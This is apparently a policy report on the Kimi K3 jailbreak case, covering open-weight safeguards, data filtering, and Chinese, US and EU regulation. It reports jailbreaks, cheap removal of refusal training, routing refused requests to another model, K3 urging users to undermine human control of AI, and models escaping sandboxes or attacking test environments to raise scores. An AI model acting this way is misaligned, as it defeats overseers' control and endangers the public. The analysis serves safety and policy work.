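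The filters did not stop the other three. In about an hour, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox. The proposal aimed to weaken a virus, so the request did not look like one the filters should block. In the last two cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep known weapons away from beginners, so the filter let most of this work through.

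Anthropic could not establish what any of the researchers intended. It described them as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Research that makes a virus more dangerous can also help with vaccines or early warning. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz about the chikungunya case in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing the research.

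Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than Anthropic's own account supports when he told Volz that they were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The researchers' efforts to disguise their work and get around Anthropic's regional restrictions look suspicious, but scientists in a blocked country would have a reason to get around the restrictions even for harmless research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

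In the chikungunya case, the platform the scientists used had a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic doesn't name the competitor. This matters for judging Kimi because one company's refusals may merely send users elsewhere, and a model that is easy to jailbreak would be an obvious place to send them.

### What follows for the Kimi answers?

Evaluations of Kimi itself provide little evidence on this question. The assessment by UK AISI and CAISI was about hacking. On the multiple-choice biology test in Agarwal's audit, K3 scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Since models two years apart score so similarly on this test, it can't show much about how useful K3 would be to someone making a weapon.

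Independent testing is also awkward. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after he sent it material from the biology tests, although he was using its models only for comparison and grading.

K3 came out a year after most of the models in the two trials, so it would be surprising if a jailbroken K3 gave beginners much less help with computer-based biology than those models did. K3 Swarm might give more, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that building a model into a larger system of tools and agents can make it more capable and produce help that the model alone would refuse to give. These are inferences from other models, since neither trial used Kimi.

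How much the answers matter also depends on what they say. Marshall and colleagues had specialists write 542 biology questions in three tiers. The top tier covers a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, the middle tier covers research with both good and harmful uses, and the lowest covers biology that a model should always discuss. Mindgard's label, "biological weapons", could apply to a detailed answer in any of these tiers. Such an answer might be a nearly harmless history of an old weapons programme, or it might give correct help with one critical step, which could be dangerous.

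Alexe, posing as a crime writer, asked a less prominent chatbot about spreading a virus and checked the replies against the scientific literature. They were broadly accurate but did not give a complete or directly usable procedure. Alexe thought they would be meaningful to someone who already had training and a laboratory.

If an allegation by Anthropic is true, a tester using Moonshot's service in the summer of 2026 could not have been certain that every answer came from Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned the replies as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It dates Moonshot's wider campaign of collecting Claude's answers to between May and July 2026, which overlaps with Mindgard's work. Anthropic is a competitor of Moonshot, and nothing connects the alleged forwarding with Mindgard's conversations.

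There is even less evidence about chemical weapons. Mindgard's published list doesn't include them, and FAR.AI's later test on chemical requests measured whether K3.1 Pro would help, not whether its answers would let anyone do more than they already could.

The Kimi jailbreak therefore removed only one obstacle, the model's refusal. An attacker would still need to get the materials and equipment and do the practical work, which would probably stop most beginners. I would worry more about someone who has laboratory training and access to equipment, and lacks only a few pieces of knowledge. That person could tell which answers were right and use them, and the 2025 trials didn't test anyone like that.

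## What difference does it make that anyone can download Kimi?

Moonshot can't enforce most of its safeguards on a downloaded copy of Kimi. A customer on Moonshot's hosted service has to get past the model's refusals, any filter around the model and any monitoring by the company. Someone with a downloaded copy faces only the refusals, and can remove those with further training. Few people own the hardware to run K3, but anyone can rent it, and several companies sell access to copies that Moonshot doesn't control.

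### Which safeguards survive the download?

Suppose two people want the same forbidden answer from K3, one through a Moonshot account and the other by running the weights on rented machines.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so both people face it at first. Even without a filter, the model refused most of the unsafe prompts in Agarwal's audit. But people who have the weights can train the model further to refuse less, and then they may not need a jailbreak. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for less than $200 of computing power. K3 is 40 times that size, so altering it would cost more and take more skill. People have already removed the refusals from Kimi K2, though, which has a trillion parameters, so size alone is not much protection. The same paper cites evidence that further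 training on harmless material also weakens refusals, so a business that adapts K3 to its own paperwork may make it less safe without noticing.

A downloaded copy of Kimi does not include the filters that run on Moonshot's computers. Whoever runs the copy can add new ones, and NVIDIA (2026), which offers a trial version of K3, makes users responsible for doing so. A bank would probably add a filter, but a person who wants help with a weapon would not.

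In Agarwal's audit, K3 tried to persuade people to undermine human control of AI in 7 per cent of test conversations on Moonshot's service and 95 per cent when the weights ran elsewhere. Moonshot's filter may account for only part of the gap, because the model was also allowed to reason before answering on Moonshot's service but not elsewhere.

No company can monitor or ban someone who runs a private copy of Kimi. Anthropic's report on biologists using Claude relied on records of their conversations. A private copy of Kimi sends no such records to anyone, so the police would have no company to ask for them.

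Later fixes don't reach a private copy unless its owner installs them. The release of K3.1 Pro, for example, did not change the copies of K3 that people already had.

| Safeguard | Moonshot's service | Another company's service | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Present | Present, unless the host alters the model | Present until the user removes it |
| Filters | Moonshot decides | The host decides | None, unless the user adds them |
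| Monitoring | Moonshot can do it | The host can do it | None |
| Bans | Moonshot can ban the user | The host can, but the user can go elsewhere | Impossible |
| Later fixes | Reach everyone at once | Arrive when the host installs them | Arrive only if the user wants them |

### Why can't Moonshot take the weights back?

The weights are ordinary computer files. When Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, downloaded K3, it counted 96 files totaling about 1.56 terabytes, which fit on an ordinary shop-bought hard drive. Each copy works as well as the original and can run without connecting to Moonshot.

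Moonshot could delete the files from Hugging Face, the site where it published them, but this would only stop new downloads from that page. People who already had the files could keep them, pass them on or publish them somewhere else. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), says there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

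The licence also has no clause that lets Moonshot AI demand that users delete the model, though it does require them to obey the law. Such a clause would bind law-abiding companies, but it wouldn't stop someone planning a murder.

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If K2.6 had been closed, Moonshot could have withdrawn it as soon as it learned of Mindgard's findings.

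### What does it take to run K3?

To run at a useful speed, K3 has to fit in the fast memory of its accelerators, and it is too big for any single chip. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. AMD (2026) confirms that its eight-chip set-up works. K3 needs at least 16 of Nvidia's slightly older B200 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, presumably for companies serving many customers at once.

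K3 can run on older chips if there are enough of them. In July, Hyperstack ran it on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together have 2,560 gigabytes of memory. The model was ready to answer questions eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack put the rent at $64 an hour, so an eight-hour day would cost $512. That is too much for someone who is merely curious, but a small group with a technically skilled member could manage it. Retraining K3 would normally need more memory than running it. K2.6 has about a third as many parameters as K3 and should be considerably cheaper to run or alter.

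Most people who want K3 without dealing with Moonshot don't need any of this hardware, because other companies run the model for them. OpenRouter passes requests to various hosts, and its *MoonshotAI* page lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a long conversation might cost less than a dollar. Microsoft's *FW Kimi K3* offers the model through a host called Fireworks AI. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Moonshot benefits too, because American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and releasing the weights lets its model run on other people's chips.

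These hosts can filter requests, keep records and ban customers, so they can limit misuse in ways that are impossible with a private copy. But standards will vary, and an attacker banned by one host can try others until a careless one accepts the requests. The company that ran the weights in Agarwal's audit, for example, had no filter in front of them.

Moonshot has some influence over the larger hosts. Its licence requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to K3 and has, with its affiliates, revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot could therefore make filters and monitoring a condition of most large-scale hosting. The public licence includes no such condition, but the private agreements might.

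### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot released K3's weights, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open-weight models. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI joined later, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported.

Companies on both sides of the debate over open models had a financial stake in it, though that doesn't settle who is right. In *25 giants raise the open-source banner*, a Chinese report for the business site Yicai, Lv (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and that free models help Meta undercut its closed rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing stock-market listings whose value depended on selling access to closed models.

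Research is a good argument for letting people download a model, and the Kimi case supports it. Zhong (2026), in a Chinese article for the technology site IT168, explains that a researcher who uses a hosted model sees mainly its final answers. If the answers change, the cause could be new weights, new standing instructions or a new filter. A researcher who has the weights can keep the model fixed and study one thing at a time. Mindgard's result would therefore be easier to check on K2.6 than on K3 Swarm.

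Privacy is another benefit, but mostly for people who run the model themselves. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep patients' records in the building. If it uses K3 through Microsoft instead, its data goes to Fireworks AI, outside Microsoft's systems, as Microsoft warns on its page.

Sometimes a private copy is also better for defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 log entries from the attack with American commercial models. According to *Silicon Valley overturns the closed-source safety narrative* (Lv, 2026), the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a security analyst from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own hardware with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The developer of a closed model could avoid such failures by giving trusted defenders special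 access, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. If only three or four companies have capable models, they can set the prices, decide which research to allow and cut off a country's access. A university or a small state that holds a model's weights doesn't depend on those companies for access.

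Whether these benefits justify the danger depends on how capable the models are. According to *MAIAM*, the NTIA, an American government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. Open models have improved a great deal since then. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports UK AISI's finding that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, governments and companies have roughly this long to prepare before anyone can run something similar without supervision, which is not much time to develop a vaccine or repair a country's software.

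### Closed models get jailbroken too

The open letter's signatories argued that relying on closed models isn't inherently safe, because people can break or misuse them too, and they can fail in ways outsiders don't see. Mindgard supplied some evidence for this in July 2026, the same month as its work on Kimi, when it showed the news site Axios a jailbreak that made Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, produce sexual and violent images.

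According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, the prompt was simple and never explicitly asked for such images. It had already worked on ChatGPT. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios. The two findings are not equally serious, because a gory picture is much less dangerous than correct advice on a biological weapon. Still, a closed model's safeguards failed against a simple attack, and Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 was also cheap to jailbreak in tests on weapons and hacking.

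Closed hosting lets a company respond to a jailbreak. SpaceXAI could block an account that sends the same suspicious request 50 times, or add a filter that protects every customer within a day. As a last resort, it could switch off image generation until it had a better fix. But a company may not use these options, and a careless closed developer could easily be less safe than a careful host of an open model.

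*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the objection further. Some companies let customers train a closed model on their own data without seeing the weights. Researchers used OpenAI's service to weaken a model's safeguards for less than 20 cents. The paper concludes that restricting open weights leaves this weakness in place. It is right about the weakness, so a closed model that customers can train without restriction may be no safer than an open one. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the training material, test the altered model and shut it down. *MAIAM* describes the same weakness in closed models and notes that the damage is irreversible only when the weights are public.

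The comparison with Grok is therefore a better excuse for Moonshot having a model that someone could jailbreak than for publishing its weights. Every developer's models can be jailbroken, but Moonshot, like any developer that publishes weights, also gave up the means of responding.

### Can a defence travel with the weights?

If a model never learned how to make a weapon, removing its refusals would not reveal that knowledge. Several teams have tried to build such models by leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

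O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on general text after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology. A keyword search flagged suspect documents. One version of the filter discarded everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The resulting models did no better than chance on weapons-related biology questions in the harder of two formats, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

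The team then tried to put the knowledge back through further training. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, generally fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up as weak at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models also learned easily to refuse medical questions,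 so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

These results are encouraging, but the protection is cheap to undo for someone with the right data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would now take less than $100 of computing power. The paper also reports an experiment on models trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect grew with model size. Training on the missing sequences restored the ability, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

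Getting suitable data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test questions and biology texts they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Anyone who could collect and check that material would probably need the model's help less than most people. Filtering should therefore do more to stop beginners than to stop experts or governments.

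A filtered model can also use information that was missing from its training data if the information is in the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material made them less able to do this, but no combination of defences they tested held up when they both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This matters for Kimi because its agents can search the web. A person could find the same pages with the same search engine, but would have to know what to look for and how to combine the information.

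Filtering the training data would also do little for some subjects on Mindgard's list. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with something harmful. Filtering could remove much of a model's knowledge of pathogens, but it is hard to see what a developer would remove to stop the model from planning an assassination, which mostly takes ordinary knowledge about travel, buildings and people's routines.

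NVIDIA's page lists K3's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't check whether Moonshot left anything out. Thorough filtering is unlikely, because K3 scored high on Agarwal's biology test, and O'Brien and colleagues used questions from the same set to measure the knowledge they were trying to remove. Moonshot later removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, but this was a more limited step because that model started from K3 and had already learned from whatever was in K3's original data. To keep such knowledge out of a future Kimi, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their models, Moonshot would have to filter the data first and train a new model from scratch. Existing copies of K2.6 and K3 would remain unchanged.

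## Which Chinese rules apply, and what can other governments do?

China's binding AI rules mostly govern services offered to the public in China and focus on what chatbots may publish. None clearly required Moonshot to check, before releasing the weights of K2.6 or K3, whether a jailbreak could get the models to help with a weapon. Chinese officials have described dangers of this kind in guidance, but companies don't have to follow it. Other governments can test Kimi, regulate the companies that host it and prosecute people who misuse it, but they have very little control over copies that people run privately.

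### Rules for services inside China

China's main AI regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to any company that offers AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, as Moonshot does with its Kimi assistant. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces them together with other ministries.

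The measures ban output that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or extremism, or spreads violence, obscenity or harmful falsehoods. They don't mention biological or chemical weapons, but advice on making them would almost certainly still be illegal, because the list ends with a ban on anything else that Chinese law prohibits. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

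However, the measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. Neither publishing weights for developers to download nor running a chatbot session for a user in Britain clearly counts as offering AI to the public there. If Mindgard's researchers worked from Britain, the measures may not have covered any of their conversations with Kimi, even though Moonshot is in Beijing.

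A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document on how to carry out the assessment. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The forbidden questions mainly concern political and social order and discrimination. The document includes a general request that companies watch for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons, but no test for this.

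Chinese developers have to produce a refusal rate anyway, which may explain why Moonshot cited a "high refusal rate" in its reply to Mindgard. A model can pass while answering one forbidden question in 20. A high refusal rate is also a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's test of K3.1 Pro showed.

The Cybersecurity Law is also binding, and an amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening safety supervision, but it doesn't specify what developers should test. The law's older, more concrete provisions require companies that operate networks in China to protect them and fix security flaws. These duties apply more clearly to Mindgard's claim about running code on Moonshot's computers than to the answers about weapons. Outside China, the law mainly targets people who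 endanger Chinese networks, so it doesn't help a foreigner threatened by someone using a Chinese model.

Chinese regulators enforce AI rules, but mostly on subjects other than jailbreaks. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular industries. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of Jianying and Jimeng AI, two apps that the CAC penalised for labelling violations. Missing labels are easier for inspectors to find than weaknesses to jailbreaks, which take skilled testers some time to uncover.

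### What the national framework covers

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is China's most detailed official account of AI risks. The committee prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the release date as 14 September, which was two days after Mindgard's blog post. The framework can't be a response to the Kimi findings, because a document of well over 100 pages in two languages must have taken far longer than two days to prepare.

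Even so, parts of the TC260 framework fit the case closely. Under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 notes that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open models, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. Another entry describes attackers who insert malicious instructions to lead a model past its guardrails, which is a jailbreak. The framework also mentions models that broke out of test environments and attacked real systems to improve their scores. Its opening principles call for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

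The previous version of the framework, version 2.0 from September 2025, listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse among its risks, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. TC260 describes version 3.0 as an update of the same classification, so it probably still covers these weapons.

None of this binds Moonshot. Mills's article overstates the framework's force when it describes it as extending oversight to open-source models and, in the summary, as "mandating" controls. In CCTV News' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026), the state broadcaster's interviewer called the framework guidance rather than mandatory law. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, agreed but said that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A regulator questioning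 Moonshot about jailbreaks could therefore cite the framework as an official description of the problem, but would still need a separate law to impose a penalty.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's centre for data and technical support, also conceded in CCTV News' *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) that China urgently needed routine professional testing of safety guardrails. Wang named contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components as other gaps. Another official described a plan to combine self-assessment by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If such a system had been working, it could have found the weakness in K2.6 during the three months between the model's release and Mindgard's test.

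### Export controls and open weights

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed tighter controls on sending AI technology abroad. Announcement No. 48 (2026), from the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Public comment closed on 15 November. While the final list is pending, companies must already register before transferring the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there.

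The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. In answers published by CCTV News, a commerce ministry spokesperson said such tools could endanger national security and "humanity's common security" if non-state actors got hold of them. That is close to the concern about Kimi, but the ministry's AI examples were about hacking. The draft's biotechnology section includes work on pathogens, but it controls the transfer of that technology to foreign companies, which is different from a chatbot's answers.

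The draft would also do little to slow the release of open weights. According to Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue* (2026), companies that open-source AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, issued almost as soon as they apply. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, which presumably includes K2.6 and K3, or access through an app, a website or a programming interface. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would count as an export, but companies that kept the model on their own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

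The draft is therefore a way for Beijing to keep track of valuable technology, with some protection against hacking tools. Mindgard did not prompt it. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported on 22 July that Beijing was considering such measures, before Mindgard had written to Moonshot. Soon after the draft appeared, an account linked to the state broadcaster reassured companies that they could keep selling abroad "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

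| Rule | Binding? | Weapons misuse | Downloaded weights | Users abroad | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | Yes | Only through general bans on illegal content | Not clearly covered | Not covered | CAC and other ministries |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Yes | Not specifically | No specific duty | Mainly people who threaten Chinese networks | CAC, police and other ministries |
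| Governance Framework 3.0 | No | On the list in version 2.0 | Described as a risk | No legal effect | Nobody, but regulators may use it as a yardstick |
| Draft export controls | Only registration so far | Malware and tools for finding software flaws | Automatic licences for new releases | Transfers abroad, but not apps or online access | Commerce ministry |

### Voluntary steps by Moonshot and its competitors

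Moonshot made its clearest public commitment with K3.1 Pro in October, when it said it aimed not to release weights that would push the limits of hacking. It still planned to publish that model's weights by 4 November, ChinaTechNews.com reported, and argued that open models help more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. The ChinaTechNews.com article mentions no similar commitment on biological or chemical weapons.

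Two of Moonshot's competitors have gone further. Ma (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that DeepSeek has published a risk management policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new M4 model and will offer them only to a limited set of research institutions in China. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes, escaped a sandbox and attacked the company's infrastructure.

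These steps show that a Chinese developer can hold back a dangerous capability and still sell its model. But they are company policies, so a company can drop them when a rival releases something better. Most of the reported examples also involve hacking, perhaps because a developer can watch a model break into the developer's own servers, while help with a pathogen is much harder to measure.

### Is Beijing neglecting catastrophic misuse?

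No Chinese authority had publicly responded to Mindgard's findings by early December 2026. The CAC may have contacted Moonshot privately, as Chinese regulators often do with companies. But without a public response, other developers can't tell from this case whether such a failure has consequences.

Critics of Chinese oversight can point out that the binding rules grew out of internet censorship and that their tests concentrate on political content. In its October analysis of Framework 2.0, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the Communist Party's focus on the risks of information content as "unwavering". Moonshot released the weights of a very capable model without publishing any results on weapons misuse, and no regulator visibly objected. On this view, Kimi could have weak safeguards against helping terrorists even if its safeguards against embarrassing the government are strong.

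The argument for the opposite view is that official thinking has changed quickly. In an earlier study, from June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as a counterpart to bodies such as UK AISI. TC260 has revised its framework every year. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes planned standards that would cover AI from development to use, partly to stop systems from escaping human control. Officials also plan legislation, but the reports give no timetable.

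There is good evidence that China recognises the danger, but much less that it makes companies act on it. A developer like Moonshot has to satisfy a regulator about political content before it serves the Chinese public, but it can apparently publish weights worldwide without showing anyone a test for biological weapons risks. The planned standards could change that if they are binding and apply to weights as well as services. Until then, the critics' description of how the system treated Kimi is the more accurate one.

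Like China, the United States uses voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, with a classified benchmark for hacking. California's SB 53 is binding, and Mills gives its maximum penalty as $1 million. But it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that K3 probably doesn't reach.

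### Testing by other governments

Because Kimi's weights are open, foreign governments can download the model and test it without Moonshot's permission, for as long as they like, on a copy that doesn't change. They can also remove its refusals and measure what the model can do without them, which matters most for a model that anyone can alter.

The British and American institutes published a preliminary assessment of K3 a week after its release, but it covered hacking rather than biological or chemical risks. The American institute, CAISI, has agreements to test models from the main American laboratories for those risks, among others, before release. A comparable test of K3 would be more useful than most of the public information so far on the Kimi case. Without publishing the dangerous answers, the institutes could report whether specialists thought that the model, with its refusals removed,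 gave more help than other models already available.

*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a comment from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that this capacity to evaluate models matters more than where they come from. The argument is persuasive, because a jailbroken American model could do the same harm. But testing alone doesn't protect anyone. If an institute finds a serious danger after the weights are released, it can warn hospitals, police and hosting companies, but it can't withdraw the model.

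### Would a ban help?

Governments can refuse to buy or use Chinese models, as several did with DeepSeek's app in 2025. This is a reasonable way to protect official data, but it has almost no effect on someone who wants help with a weapon, because that person is unlikely to be using a government computer.

The Trump administration considered going further after K3 appeared. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), another Global Times article, cites an Axios report that parts of the administration had previously tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that Kimi had revived the effort. The Chinese experts in the article dismissed the effort as fear of losing technological dominance. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) attributes Washington's concern to the spread of Chinese models overseas and the pace of China's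 progress. The debate took place in July, well before Mindgard published, so it was not a reaction to the jailbreak.

A ban on commercial use would probably persuade large American companies to stop hosting Kimi. This could reduce safety, because those companies are the hosts most likely to filter requests and keep records, and people who still wanted the model could use a host in another country. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, argues that everyone outside America would still have access and that a ban could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

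The cost of a ban would fall mainly on businesses. Chatham House cites an estimate by A16Z, an American investment firm, that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A16Z has an interest in cheap models because it invests in start-ups, but a ban would be expensive even if the true share were half that.

Rules for hosts look more promising. A government could require any company that sells access to a powerful open model to filter requests about weapons, keep records for a limited period and investigate customers who repeatedly try to get round the filters. Most people who can't afford to run K3 themselves depend on such companies. The same duty could apply to American, Chinese and European models, so no one would have to prove that Kimi is worse than the rest. It wouldn't cover people who rent computing power and load the weights themselves, or hosts in countries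 without the rule.

### Duties under EU law

The European Union's AI Act could apply to Moonshot directly, because it covers companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". These developers must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including with attacks of the kind Mindgard carried out. The EU's code of practice for them lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to assess. The Act relieves some open-source models of paperwork, but these duties still apply to open-source models with systemic risk.

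The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training as six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the line at about 16 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10^25

Moonshot trained the original K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the much larger K3 probably saw at least as many, which would likely put it above the threshold. K2, with 32 billion active parameters, took about 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train. K2.6 had more training after that but may still fall below the threshold, in which case the European Commission would have to designate it individually for the systemic-risk rules to apply. The threshold is only a rough measure of risk, since Mindgard says it got both K3 and K2.6 to give harmful help.

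Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recent delays to the Act don't remove this power, because they apply to high-risk systems, a category meant for uses such as hiring and medical devices. Mills reports that the deadlines for those systems have moved to December 2027 and August 2028.

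Enforcing the law against Moonshot would be harder than enforcing it against a company based in the EU. The Commission could press Moonshot through its European customers or restrict the model's sale, and Moonshot would have a commercial reason to cooperate if it wanted access to the European market. But a fine would not undo the release of the weights. The law could do the most good before the next release, by requiring Moonshot to produce the kind of tests missing from its K3 model card.

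### Cooperation with Beijing

China's main proposal for international rules is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping promised to work through the new body with countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. Xi also called for AI to stay under human control. Chatham House regards WAICO as a competitor to American-led efforts and thinks China and the United States focus too much on who may have AI models and too little on what the models do.

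TC260's framework gives WAICO a role in coordinating standards, and the draft export controls would set easier terms for technology that WAICO members share. At the same conference in Shanghai, the CAC launched an initiative on trustworthy AI agents that would cover their safety throughout their working life, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. These are plans for cooperation. A common test for weapons misuse or an agreed procedure for reporting jailbreaks would be a better sign of practical effect.

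A channel between British and Chinese safety bodies might have helped in this case. Mindgard spent weeks without a reply from Moonshot. UK AISI could have passed the report to a Chinese counterpart, which would have had a better chance of getting the company's attention. China and the United States set up a similar channel for communicating about incidents in September, along with a dialogue on advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Such a channel requires much less trust than a treaty, but both sides would still need confidence that the other wouldn't use the details for an attack, so the early messages might have to leave out the method.

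bdnews24.com reported that Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, doubts international regulation can keep pace with AI. The dates in the Kimi case support this. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, while parts of the EU's law won't apply until 2028 and China's planned legislation has no date. Government testers, however, published within those 11 days. International agreements may therefore work better if they set lasting rules, such as who tests a model and whom they tell, and leave the technical thresholds to bodies that can change them quickly.

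### Can the police find the people who misuse it?

Woodward and Garraghan both called for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. This approach has the advantage of not depending on China or on a perfect safeguard. Many countries would need few new offences, because making a biological weapon is already a crime almost everywhere. In Britain, a person can be prosecuted just for possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless they have a reasonable excuse. That exception matters for red-teamers, because their work can look the same as an attacker's and differ only in its purpose.

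Police can find the person fairly easily when a hosted service cooperates, because the company can notice the requests, save the conversation and give them an account name or payment details. Foreign police would have more difficulty with Moonshot's own service, because Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval.

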